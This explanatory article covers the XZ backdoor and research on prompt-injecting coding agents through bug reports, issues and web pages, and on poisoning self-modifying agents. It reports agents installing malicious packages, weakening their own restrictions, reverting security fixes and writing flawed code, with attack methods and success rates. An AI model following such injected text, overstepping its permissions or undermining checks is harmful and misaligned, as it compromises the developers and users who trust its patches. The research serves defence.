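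On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added two test files to the XZ repository with the backdoor hidden inside them. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files for testing, and XZ's README had long explained that people had made many of them by hand and had no more readable source for them. The next day Jia Tan released version 5.6.0. Its uploaded archive contained an altered copy of a common build script, which extracted the hidden code during compilation and added it to liblzma. Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March with a revised backdoor.

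According to *xz backdoor*, Collin's own account, Jia Tan created and signed the archives of both backdoored versions. The script that triggered the backdoor was never in the Git repository, and without it the test files are harmless.

The target was the OpenSSH server, which administrators use to log in to machines remotely. OpenSSH does not use liblzma itself, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to work with systemd, the program that starts a system's services. This modification also loaded liblzma. On an affected server, anyone with a particular private key could run commands without logging in.

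Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who develops the PostgreSQL database, noticed that SSH logins were taking a lot of processor time on a development version of Debian. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a failed login took about 0.3 seconds before the affected library was installed and 0.8 seconds after. He first suspected Debian's package, then traced the cause to XZ's own releases. He alerted Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

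By then the affected versions had reached Debian's testing and unstable branches, Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta, but they had reached few systems in ordinary use. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. Debian went back to an older version, and Arch Linux began building XZ from the Git repository instead of from the archive.

If the backdoor had not slowed logins, it might have reached the next stable releases. Jia Tan had already dealt with the Valgrind errors by publishing a misleading fix and then quietly changing the hidden code. On 5 March, systemd's developers merged an unrelated proposal to stop loading liblzma, which might have defeated the attack. Cox relays a suggestion that the attacker knew this change was coming and hurried.

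### Which checks would have exposed the XZ backdoor

Reading the repository could at most have raised suspicion. Freund points out that no test in 5.6.0 used the newly added test files, and a careful reviewer might have asked why the project had added them. Lins and colleagues suggest storing the commands that generate test files instead of the files themselves, so that reviewers can read them. They also recommend requiring a second person's approval before a merge, but XZ had only two maintainers and one of them was the attacker.

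Comparing the repository with the release archive would have revealed the altered script, but the archive also contained many legitimate files that the repository lacked, so the script's presence was unremarkable. To find the added line, a reviewer would also have had to compare the script with its usual published version. Lins and colleagues looked at where Debian gets the source for roughly 61 packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting platform generates from the repository, and for 9 the researchers could not identify the exact origin.

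Lins and colleagues note that a reproducible build would not have helped if everyone had started from the same compromised archive. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, argues that a different comparison would have worked. *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) proposes rebuilding a package from an independently obtained source archive and checking whether the result matches the original build bit for bit. But Freund found that XZ's altered script added the backdoor only while building a Debian or RPM package on certain Linux systems. A tester who compiled both archives under other conditions could have got two clean, identical libraries, so the rebuild has to follow the distribution's own procedure closely.

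The signature on the XZ Utils release was valid, as it was at SolarWinds. SolarWinds had signed its file without knowing what was in it, but Jia Tan had the authority to sign the release and knew what it contained.

Researchers have since tried two other checks on the compromised version. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) presents Foreman, a tool that watches which files each step of a build reads. The researchers set a rule that the compile step should not open XZ's test folder, and Foreman warned about exactly the two files with the hidden code. They already knew where the backdoor was, but the rule is reasonable for almost any project. It resembles a sandbox's limits on file access, and it worked because the build had to fetch the backdoor from a folder that compilation should not need. A function with certificate checking turned off, as in the earlier example, needs no unusual file access,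 so Foreman would not flag it.

The other check, in *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), compared the compiled liblzma from version 5.6.0 with the one from 5.4.7. A language model summarised the functions that had changed, and a model then judged whether the change was malicious. GPT-5 judged it malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini agreed when given GPT-5's summaries but called the change benign when given its own. This method doesn't depend on where the tampering happened, so in principle it could also catch a flaw that was already in the source. However, XZ was a favourable case because the backdoor added code that a compression library doesn't need. One changed setting in a function that fetches web pages would stand out much less.

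### Where an injected agent comes in

A developer turns an idea for a program into source code, a build turns the source into an executable, and the project releases the executable to users. With XZ, the last two steps were reversed, because the project released source and the distributions built it. Most checks compare the result of one step with the result of the step before. A reviewer compares the source with the idea, a rebuild compares the executable with the source, and a signature check compares the user's copy with what the project released. A check can expose tampering only if it happened between the two things being compared.

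| Case | Where the tampering happened | Does reading the repository expose it? | Does comparing the release archive with the repository expose it? | Does rebuilding from the repository expose it? | Does the signature expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | In the build, through the compiler | No | No | Only with a clean compiler | No |
| SolarWinds | In the build, through a swapped source file | No | No, the repository and the stored source agree | Yes, on a clean machine | No |
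| XZ Utils | In the release archive, with hidden code in the repository's test files | It might raise suspicion | Yes, if someone examines every added file | Yes, under the distribution's build conditions | No |
| Injected coding agent | Before the source is committed | Yes, if the reviewer recognises the flaw | No | No | No |

A prompt injection acts while the agent is turning an idea into source code. Once the function that accepts any certificate is in the repository, every later check uses the flawed source as its reference. SolarWinds' three build environments would produce matching builds, and the release archive would match the repository. Signed build records, such as those defined by the SLSA framework, would correctly identify the flawed source as the origin of the release.

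Log4j, a widely used logging library for Java, shows how long a flaw can last once it is in the source. Hamer and colleagues recount that in 2013 a member of the project's community requested a feature and wrote a patch for it that accidentally introduced a serious vulnerability. The project's developers reviewed and accepted the patch, and the vulnerability remained in Log4j until a security developer at Alibaba reported it in November 2021. Attackers then used it to install ransomware and steal data, among other things. A deliberately planted flaw that got past the reviewers would have reached users in the same way.

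An attacker who works through an agent can skip the parts of these two operations that took the most effort. The SolarWinds intruders had to break into the company and study its build system for months. Jia Tan contributed for more than a year before gaining the right to merge changes and publish releases, and for about another year before adding the backdoor. Somebody who plants text in a bug report or a web page needs to do neither, because the agent already works for a trusted developer and submits its patch with that developer's access. Przymus and Durieux raise a separate concern, that language models could make Jia Tan's approach easier by producing believable contributions. An agent that runs in a project's own automation can also expose the later stages to attack, as in the Cline release.

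An attacker who plants instructions in text for an AI agent to read has much less control than the SolarWinds intruders or Jia Tan had. The SolarWinds intruders chose every line of their backdoor, tested the method in advance and removed the evidence afterward. Jia Tan could repair the XZ Utils backdoor when it caused errors and write to distributions asking them to adopt the new version. An attack by injected instruction depends on the agent opening the text, following the instruction and writing a flaw that works, and then on a reviewer accepting the patch. If the project is private, the attacker may never learn whether any of this happened.

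XZ's backdoor worked only for the holder of one private key, so other criminals could not have used it even after Freund published his findings. If an attacker plants an ordinary vulnerability instead, anyone who finds it can use it, including the attacker's rivals, but it looks like a mistake.

A flaw written by an injected agent is harder to clean up than the XZ backdoor. After the disclosure, Collin could review everything Jia Tan had contributed to XZ over almost three years, and he confirmed the eight malicious commits. An injected agent's commit carries the name of the developer who ran it and sits among that person's honest work, so investigators have no suspect account to start from.

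## Experiments in which bug reports lead agents to write vulnerable patches

Most public projects let anyone with an account file a bug report, so researchers have mainly used bug-repair agents to measure how often an outsider's text leads an agent to write an exploitable flaw.

The 2024 Malicious Programming Prompt study, by John Heibel and Daniel Lowd, was an early test of whether an attacker's text could lead a model to write vulnerable code. The attacker supplied a small part of the prompt for a programming task, and the model wrote otherwise working code that contained a vulnerability. The study assumed that the attacker's text was already in the prompt. With a repair agent, the text enters the prompt through the project's normal procedure, because the agent starts by reading a bug report written by a stranger.

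Most later experiments use SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. An issue is an entry in a project's public list of bugs and requests. SWE-bench pairs each issue with the project's code as it was at the time and with tests that a correct fix must pass. Researchers write a hostile issue or alter a real one, give it to an agent, and examine the patch.

### Fifty-one hostile reports

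In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) followed hostile reports through a repair process, from the first filter to the final review. They used Devstral, an open-weight model small enough to run on a home computer, to write 51 reports about five Python projects, including the web framework Django and the package installer pip. The repair agent was SWE-agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, which led a SWE-bench ranking when the evaluation began in May 2025. They did all the work on isolated copies of the projects.

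SWE-agent produced a patch for every report. A security researcher and a penetration tester read the patches together and judged that 46 of the 51, or 90%, did what the attacker wanted.

| Aim of the report | Reports | Patches the attacker wanted | Patches that failed the test suite | Reports the best filter flagged | Patches with a security hint from Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
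| Add insecure code | 14 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Attack the machine that runs CI | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Waste effort on a plausible but pointless report | 8 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Make the agent do an unrelated task | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 46 | 12 | 24 | 30 |

The 90% success rate covers very different kinds of harm. Thirteen reports were meant only to waste the project's time and computing budget or to show control over the agent, and all of them succeeded. Ten led the agent to write test code that would leak secrets or contact an outside server when CI ran it. Good isolation of the CI machine would limit that harm. The other 28 were aimed at the product itself, and 23 of them (82%) succeeded. Isolating the agent or the CI machine would do nothing to stop these attacks.

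A project can have another model screen each report before the agent sees it. Przymus and colleagues tried several ready-made guard models, which look for injected instructions or harmful intent. Meta's LlamaGuard flagged none of the 51 reports, its PromptGuard models flagged 3, and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 5. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, flagging 24 (47%) with a short prompt to check whether anything about the report looked suspicious. It flagged only 18 when it had to reply in a fixed data format instead of plain text. All the filters together caught 32, but they also raised more false alarms on honest reports.

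After the repair, the researchers ran each project's full test suite. Twelve of the 51 patches failed, four caused a few new failures but stayed within the number that the project tolerates, and 35 caused none. The suites had their highest rejection rate, half, on patches that undid a security fix, probably because developers who fix a vulnerability often also add a test for it. They rejected none of the patches aimed at CI. A patch can also change the tests or the CI settings, which gives the attacker some control over the check.

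Two automatic reviewers then checked the patches. CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding vulnerabilities in source code, flagged none. GitHub Copilot's review comments contained a security hint for 30 patches, which gives the study's figure of 58% for checks after the repair. That figure is generous, because only one hint was among Copilot's high-confidence comments, and a person still has to decide whether any hint means that the patch is malicious. For 17 patches, a hint was among the low-confidence comments, which a reviewer has to open. The best filter and Copilot together covered 35 of the 51 attacks, but missed 5 of the 14 attempts to undo a security fix.

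Costs also favour the attacker. On average, writing a report cost about $0.0003, screening it with o4-mini cost about nine times as much, and running the repair agent on it cost $0.87. An attacker whose reports fail can file many more, though a sudden increase in reports would attract attention.

### Undoing an earlier security fix

The bug reports that targeted earlier fixes succeeded in 13 of 14 cases, the highest rate among those aimed at the product. Any project that publishes its security fixes gives an attacker a list of candidates. The attacker only has to get the agent to delete a check, which brings back a vulnerability from the old code without the agent writing anything that looks dangerous.

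Przymus and colleagues illustrate this with a fix that made Django's function for removing HTML tags reject certain abnormal input. The hostile report described the new check as a bug that broke legitimate pages. LlamaGuard classified the report as harmless, GPT-4.1 mini classified it as suitable for automatic repair, and SWE-agent then removed the check. Copilot's summary of the pull request described the deleted code as unused. Copilot's three low-confidence comments stayed hidden, and CodeQL found nothing wrong.

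Scanners struggle because they look for dangerous patterns in code, and a missing check leaves no pattern to find unless somebody has written a rule for that particular project. Guard models struggle because they look for text that tries to override their instructions or asks for harm. A complaint about an over-strict check does neither, and honest users often file such complaints, sometimes with good reason.

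The usual account of prompt injection also fits this case poorly. The model can't simply favour its user over the outsider who wrote the issue, because the user has told it to resolve the issue, and that means doing what the outsider asks. An agent that ignored such reports would be useless for repairs. To refuse correctly, it would have to find out why the check exists, for example from the project's history, and conclude that the protection matters more to the project than satisfying the complaint. Przymus and colleagues suggest giving agents standing rules for each project, such as never reverting a security fix, but they did not test this.

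An experienced developer and a security specialist read the reports and found them plausible at first glance, but thought that a person who looked into them properly would stop most of them. There is separate evidence on whether reviewers do look into reports properly.

### Flaws in patches that also fix the bug

Some of those 51 patches would never have been merged, because they broke the test suite or did nothing useful. Three other groups have been stricter, counting an attack as successful only if the patch fixes the real bug, passes all the tests and contains the flaw.

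Peng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When “Correct” Is Not Safe*, added a suggestion in the style of a helpful developer to real issues. They tested three agents with four models each, and used only issues that each agent-model pair could solve without the suggestion. A language model then judged whether each passing patch contained the intended flaw.

Success rates depended mostly on the kind of flaw. They ranged from 15.0% to 56.3% when the suggestion led towards exposing sensitive information, for example by writing it to a log. For the other three kinds (cross-site scripting, SQL injection and code injection), all but one of the 36 rates were below 15% and many were zero. Peng and colleagues think that a request for extra logging looks harmless, and that agents have learned to avoid the functions that make code injection possible.

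They also conclude that stronger models may be easier to mislead because such models follow instructions better. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average success rate, 14.0%, but nearly all of that came from information exposure, where the rate reached 52% to 56%. On the other three flaws it never exceeded 3%. A fairer reading is that this model had learned to recognise some dangerous code very well but had not learned that logging can be a risk.

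In another test, Peng and colleagues recorded the steps an agent took on a clean issue, then put the hostile suggestion into the conversation, replayed the same steps and let the model write the patch. With the Kimi K2 model, 47.5% of these attempts still produced the information-exposure flaw, compared with 54.2% in the ordinary attack. Someone monitoring which files the agent opened and which commands it ran would have seen nothing unusual before the patch. The researchers attribute the result to contamination of the model's internal state, though they did not examine that state. A simpler explanation is that the suggestion was still in the prompt when the model wrote the code. Telling the agent in its standing instructions to write secure code helped a little, lowering the ordinary attack's success rate from 54.2% to 43.3%.

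In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate method called SWExploit. It rewrites a real issue so that the text still describes the original bug but makes the flaw appear to be part of the repair. It can revise the text up to ten times based on the agent's output. The researchers ran it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues, with three agents and five models from 2024 and 2025 (Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro). The main test used a flaw that lets an attacker run operating-system commands.

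Among patches that passed all the tests, the share with the flaw ranged from 0.71 to 0.91. Three earlier methods, adapted for the comparison, reached at most 0.20. The 0.91 needs some care, because it comes from a pair of agent and model that fixed only 11% of the bugs. An attacker cares about the share of all attempts that end in a mergeable patch with the flaw in it, which is

share of attempts that pass the tests × share of passing patches that contain the flaw.

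For that pair the result is 0.11 × 0.91, or about 10%. For SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, it is 0.45 × 0.87, or about 39%, the highest of the twelve combinations. The more capable agent was more useful to the attacker because it could also fix the bug.

In this study, "vulnerable" means that Bandit, a static analyser that scans source code, flags the code and that other code in the project calls it. The second condition explains much of why the earlier methods did poorly, since they often led agents to write a flawed function that nothing called. A flag from a static analyser is weaker evidence than a working exploit. Chen and colleagues also tried to trigger the flaws with handwritten inputs that only made the program create a folder. This worked for between 10% and 73% of the passing patches, depending on the agent and model. They treat these figures as a lower bound because they tried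 only a few inputs.

Two of the same researchers contributed to *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), which tested newer models. The researchers wrote 750 hostile issues, one for each of five kinds of flaw on each of 150 SWE-bench tasks, and gave every model the same text. To count as a success, a patch had to pass the tests and contain the intended flaw, connected to the repaired code. The researchers also ran patches in a container to confirm that the flaw could be triggered. The success rate was 52.5% for GPT-5 mini, 54.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 48.5% for DeepSeek-R.

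The researchers had selected the issues to some extent, keeping only those that had led an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the flaw. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that such attacks work only when tuned to one system.

Trad and colleagues also reran attacks from SWExploit on the three newer models. Only 18.8% to 26.4% succeeded, far below the earlier results. The rerun cannot show whether the newer models resist such attacks better or the texts used were less effective. SWExploit published the hostile issues for only one of the five kinds of flaw, so the researchers had to reconstruct the rest, and nobody revised the texts for the new models.

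### How little the tests reveal

In the figures from Trad and colleagues, patches with the flaw passed the tests about as often as patches overall, so passing the tests was little evidence that a patch was secure. With GPT-5 mini, 81.7% of patches contained the flaw, and 52.5% both contained it and passed the tests. The pass rate was therefore 64% (52.5 / 81.7) among patches with the flaw, compared with 63.5% among all patches. The two rates were 72% and 73% for MiniMax-M2.5, and both were 64% for DeepSeek-R.

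The tests stopped about a third of the flawed patches. They stopped patches without the flaw at the same rate, evidently because the agent had failed to fix the original bug or had broken something else. A maintainer could therefore tell almost nothing about whether a patch had the flaw from the fact that it passed. SWExploit found the same pattern. With SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4, 83% of all patches had the flaw, compared with 87% of those that passed.

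Functional tests cover only the inputs a developer chose, which is why the certificate function in the earlier example passed them. A security requirement has to hold for every input, including those an attacker will choose.

A maintainer also cannot detect these attacks by looking for a sudden drop in an agent's performance. GPT-5 mini fixed 55.3% of the clean issues and 63.5% of the hostile ones. Trad and colleagues suggest that the hostile text also helped the model with the real repair, because it has to explain in detail how to write the code.

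Ordinary tests also miss flaws that agents write without any attacker. Peng and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 4.3% to 6.0% of the passing patches that the simplest of their agents wrote for clean issues. Most projects lack security tests, but *Is Vibe Coding Safe* (2025) includes them in its benchmark, SusVibes. Agents add features to existing projects, and human-written tests check whether the code works and is secure. The agent that did best on function produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. The failure rate is much higher than in Peng and colleagues' study partly because every SusVibes task has a known potential vulnerability and a test for it.

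### Asking another program to find the flaw

Static analysers missed most of the test-passing patches that Trad and colleagues knew to be vulnerable. Semgrep flagged between 31.6% and 39.6% of the vulnerable patches, depending on the model that wrote them, and Bandit flagged between 10.4% and 13.2%. Semgrep did better on flaws that involved a recognisably dangerous function, such as one that runs commands, and worse on flaws whose danger depended on context. The SWExploit study used Bandit to decide which patches were vulnerable, so its method would have missed most of these flaws.

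Language models found more but made many mistakes. Trad and colleagues asked four of them to classify the issues before any repair. Their average accuracy was 62.3% with a list of warning signs in the prompt and 44.5% without it. They averaged 55.4% when given the patch and the static analyser's findings. When given the issue as well, they averaged 65.9%, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.8%. The same model with the same evidence reached 98.1% on the older SWExploit attacks, so a detector's score on known attacks is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones.

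The model missed hostile requests most often because it mistook them for ordinary bug fixes or features (359 cases). In another 161 cases, it had looked for an explicit sign of bad intent.

Chen and colleagues had similar trouble in 2025. A detector of harmful language did no better than chance, because the hostile issues contained no harmful language. Rewording each issue before the agent read it barely changed the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, was right 60% to 71% of the time on a sample that was half hostile and half honest.

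Such accuracy is less useful in a real project, where nearly all reports are honest. Suppose a judge is right 71% of the time on both honest and hostile reports. Given a thousand honest reports and one hostile one, it would raise about 290 false alarms and still have a 29% chance of missing the attack. A maintainer would soon stop reading the alarms. The judge may still help choose which patches need a slower review.

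### Unsafe actions instead of flawed code

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, July 2026) gave malicious issues to three commercial products that many developers use, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. The researchers made 696 malicious variants of six genuine issues from two Python projects, SymPy and requests, and tested each variant on six pairings of product and model. The agent carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 of the 4,176 runs (66.5%).

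Singh and colleagues measured different outcomes from the studies of vulnerable patches. According to *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026), an article about the benchmark, the agents did the following:

| What the issue led the agent to do | Success rate | Where the harm falls |
|---|---|---|
| Install a malicious package | 96.6% | The host, when the agent runs the command |
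| Weaken the settings that restrict the agent | 84.7% | The host and later sessions |
| Create a hidden script that runs later | 59.8% | The machine where the script runs |
| Start thousands of processes | 24.9% | The host |

None of these attacks puts a vulnerability in the code that the user asked for. A sandbox can restrict the commands that install a package or start processes. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* points out that the benchmark left out the command-line version of Codex, whose default network block would have prevented the download. The two attacks that write files are closer to the problem of output integrity, because a changed settings file or a hidden script can enter the repository with the rest of the patch and affect whoever uses the repository next.

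Singh and colleagues found that refusals came almost entirely from the models rather than the software around them. A September article also called *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) breaks down the 1,400 runs in which the attack failed. The model refused outright in 82.9% of them and treated the source of the text as untrusted in 17.1%. The agent framework's defences stopped none of the attacks. The choice of model therefore mattered a great deal. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 carried out 41.1% of the attacks, while Codex Desktop with GPT-5.3 Codex carried out 84.8%.

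The 4,176 runs make these rates look more precise than they are. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, a catalogue entry on the benchmark, stresses that all the variants derive from six issues in two projects, and that the researchers used a single instruction from the developer. Changing the layout, language or position in the text made almost no difference. Variants of one issue therefore probably succeed or fail together, so there are far fewer independent trials than runs.

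### From issue text to web pages

In the certificate example, the hostile text was on a documentation page that the agent opened itself. Most of these experiments put the text in the issue, but Singh and colleagues also tried issue comments, PDF files, source code comments, image descriptions and external websites. The attack worked in 72.2% of runs with the text on a website, the same rate as with the text in the issue. Only image descriptions were much less effective, at 16.7%.

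That is good evidence that agents are not much more suspicious of web pages than of issues. But it counts an attack as successful when the agent takes an unsafe action, such as installing a package, and the agent reached the website while handling a malicious issue. Peng and colleagues also considered web pages. They describe an honest developer who copies text from a contaminated tutorial into an issue, and argue that the agent cannot distinguish this from a deliberate attack, so their experiment tests only issue text. *Trojan Horse* (2026) better separates the attacker's text from the request by hiding the text in a repository and giving the agent an ordinary task that never refers to it. This is closer to an agent finding a malicious page by chance, though the text is still in the project and not on the web.

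None of these experiments measures how often a fetched page alone causes an agent to write vulnerable code, and that rate could be lower or higher than the rates for issues. The agent has to open the page, and the model has less reason to obey it because it is not the task. But programmers consult documentation to learn how to write a call, so an agent may follow a page that recommends an insecure setting for the same reason it would follow good advice, even if the page doesn't give it an order.

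### Why the success rates differ so much

Some tests of injected instructions have found far lower success rates. *CodeIPI*, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives an agent a genuine bug to fix and hides malicious instructions in issues, code comments and README files. GPT-4.1 fully complied in 1 of 35 such cases. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026) replayed attacks that had appeared on GitHub against five models. The attacks failed on four of them and worked about one time in five on the other, a small, fast model.

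| Study | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Przymus and colleagues, reports aimed at the product | Experts judge that the patch does what the attacker wanted | 82% |
| Peng and colleagues | The patch passes the tests and a language model finds the intended flaw | 0% to 56%, by flaw, agent and model |
| Chen and colleagues | The patch passes the tests and a static analyser flags the flaw | About 8% to 39% of all attempts |
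| Trad and colleagues | The patch passes the tests and contains the intended, connected flaw | 48.5% to 54.0% |
| Singh and colleagues | The agent carries out an unsafe action | 66.5% |
| UK AISI | The agent fully follows a hidden malicious instruction | 3% for GPT-4.1 |

Success rates vary partly because the studies define success differently. Requiring a patch to fix the real bug lowers the rate for any agent that often fails at repairs, and Przymus and colleagues did not require it. When Chen and colleagues adapted the Przymus method to their own test, at most 7% of passing patches contained the flaw. However, they had also changed the task. The Przymus reports could ask the agent to remove a protection, while the issues in Chen's test had to get the agent to add a flaw that lets an attacker run commands and still fix a real bug.

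The attacker's choice of request matters at least as much. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the same model wrote secrets to a log in more than half of the attempts but almost never introduced an SQL injection vulnerability. A hidden instruction unrelated to the bug is more suspicious than a request to relax a check, add logging or use an older hash function, which resembles ordinary maintenance. GPT-4.1 is older than most of the models in the table, so its low rate on CodeIPI is unlikely to reflect better training against injection. The instructions it received were probably easier to recognise.

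Researchers also select attacks that work, which raises the success rates. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automatically generates attacks on assistant agents that keep memories and settings between tasks. An attack succeeds if it causes a harmful change of state, such as a poisoned settings file or a deleted document. A little over 30% of the generated attacks worked against the agent used for screening. Li and colleagues used the results to build RedClaw-Bench, a benchmark of 330 cases, on which the attack success rate exceeded 50% for most of the systems they tested. The systems that resisted more attacks gave up a good deal of usefulness. Trad and colleagues screened their issues in a similar way, and SWExploit revises a text until it works or the attempts run out.

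A selected attack is a fair model of a patient attacker who can test attacks on a copy of the agent, which is easy to do when a public project uses a well-known repair agent. The replayed GitHub attacks suggest that it overstates what a careless attacker would achieve. All the vulnerable-patch studies also assume that the project gives the report to an agent without a person choosing it first, and most stop at the point where a maintainer would open the pull request.

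## An experiment with coding agents that rewrite themselves

A hostile bug report affects one patch. The repair agent starts on the next bug with the same tools and instructions, so the attacker has to reach it again. Some experimental agents instead rewrite their own tools and instructions after practising on sample tasks, and keep the changes in the next version. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether an outsider who supplied the practice tasks could make later versions of an agent write vulnerable code in ordinary work.

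The experiment mainly used the flaw from the earlier example, a function that fetches a web address with certificate checking turned off. A system called Hyperagents, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote this flaw into 30 of 30 solutions after practising on poisoned tasks and 0 of 30 after practising on clean ones. Other combinations of system and model gave mixed results.

### How these agents revise themselves

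The software around a coding agent's model, often called the harness, contains the agent's tools, standing instructions and working procedure. In the self-modifying agents that Roesner and Kohno studied, the model stays fixed and the harness changes. The agent attempts a set of practice tasks, and a program scores the results. A model reads the records of those attempts and proposes a change, which the agent makes by editing its own files. The new version attempts the tasks again, and the cycle repeats.

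The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, the DGM, that relies on test scores instead. The DGM keeps an archive of working versions and picks one to modify, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. Over 80 rounds, its score on a human-checked subset of SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, partly because the agent had built itself more precise editing tools.

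Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe SICA, which always builds on the best version so far. They define "best" with a utility function. For a task that the agent finishes in time, it is

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s)).

A version scores higher if it passes more tests, costs less or finishes sooner. The formula has no term for security, so an insecure solution that passes a test a secure one fails will score higher if cost and speed are equal. Robeyns and colleagues point out that developers could add safety tests to the practice set.

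*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to the DGM, also called Hyperagents, that combines two agents in one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent modifies both of them, so the method of making improvements can itself change. The field is growing quickly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another descendant of the DGM, and Live-SWE-agent, which revises its tools while working on a task.

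The DGM and Hyperagents were both run in sandboxes. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues say the sandbox limits what the agent can do to the host. They also warn that changes made only to raise a benchmark score might introduce vulnerabilities. Roesner and Kohno's attack is designed to cause this, and it needs no access that the sandbox would block.

### An attacker who supplies only practice tasks

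In this scenario, the attacker writes the practice tasks and the tests that score them, but cannot tamper with the starting agent, its harness or the model. An attacker might publish a new benchmark and wait for somebody to use it, or circulate an altered copy of a well-known one. This is plausible because developers of these systems routinely have them practise on public collections that other people assembled, such as SWE-bench.

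The practice tasks are untrusted content, but unlike the prompt injections in earlier experiments, they need not contain any instructions for the model to follow. The agent writes the harmful instruction itself to raise its score, so a filter that looks for commands in incoming text would find little. In Biba's terms, the tasks are a low-integrity source, and under his low-water-mark policy every version descended from an agent that had read them would be low-integrity too.

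Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had already described the danger in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*. They list "curriculum poisoning" among the threats to such agents and argue that self-modification turns attacks that would end with a session into lasting ones. Roesner and Kohno carried out the attack from start to finish on coding agents.

The researchers prepared five poisoned tasks and five clean ones. Code could pass the poisoned tasks only with certificate checking turned off, while ordinary code that checked certificates passed the clean ones. Each agent practiced on one set for several rounds, then solved ten new tasks three times each, for 30 solutions per agent. The new tasks were neutral, meaning they neither required nor suggested turning off the check.

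The runs on clean tasks are an important control because self-modifying agents can pick up bad habits without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had agents create a tool for one harmless task and then gave them a similar task where security mattered. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, either because the tool had a vulnerability or because they used a sound tool carelessly. Each of the 25 cases targeted a known type of vulnerability, so the rate is probably lower in everyday work. Even so, a flaw in an evolved agent's code is weak evidence of an attack unless the same agent avoids the flaw after practicing on clean tasks.

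### Results by system and model

| System | Model | Flawed solutions after poisoned practice, by run | Flawed solutions after clean practice, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, modified by the researchers | gpt-oss-120b | 0/30, 0/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| DGM, modified by the researchers | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| DGM, modified by the researchers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0/30, 0/30 | Not reported |
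| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30 | Not reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |

Every run ended with the flaw in all 30 solutions or in none, so the solutions from one run are far from independent evidence, and counting runs is more informative. Seven of the eleven poisoned runs produced an agent that always wrote the flaw, and none of the eight clean runs did. The sample is small, but the difference is hard to explain except by the poisoned tasks.

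DGM's developers instructed the model that proposes changes to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, partly to stop the agent from tailoring itself to the benchmark. In preliminary experiments with those instructions, the agent never built the kind of tool that the attack depends on. Roesner and Kohno therefore rewrote the instructions to welcome such tools, a change their attacker could not have made. The DGM rows show what might happen in a similar system with looser instructions, not that the published DGM is vulnerable.

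Even in the modified DGM, the attack worked with only one of three models, Qwen3.5-397B, which built tools that produced code without the certificate check and then relied on them in its later work. In one of its two runs, gpt-oss-120b built a tool that turned the check off by default, but never used it and instead wrote safe code directly. Sonnet 4.5 built one tool that searched for valid certificates and another that turned the check off only on request.

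Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless wrote the flaw every time in SICA and Hyperagents, which needed no changes to their instructions. Both systems leave the agent freer to decide what to improve. They also added standing instructions for the agent instead of building tools. This may matter because a standing instruction is already in the prompt, while a model has to decide to call a tool. But Roesner and Kohno varied systems and models together, so they caution that they cannot say exactly what made the difference.

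Some of the new instructions had worse effects than their wording suggested. With both models, SICA's instruction seemed to tell the agent to skip the check only where a server's certificate made that necessary, but the agent skipped it on ordinary public sites with valid certificates. Someone who read the instruction without testing the agent might have thought it reasonable.

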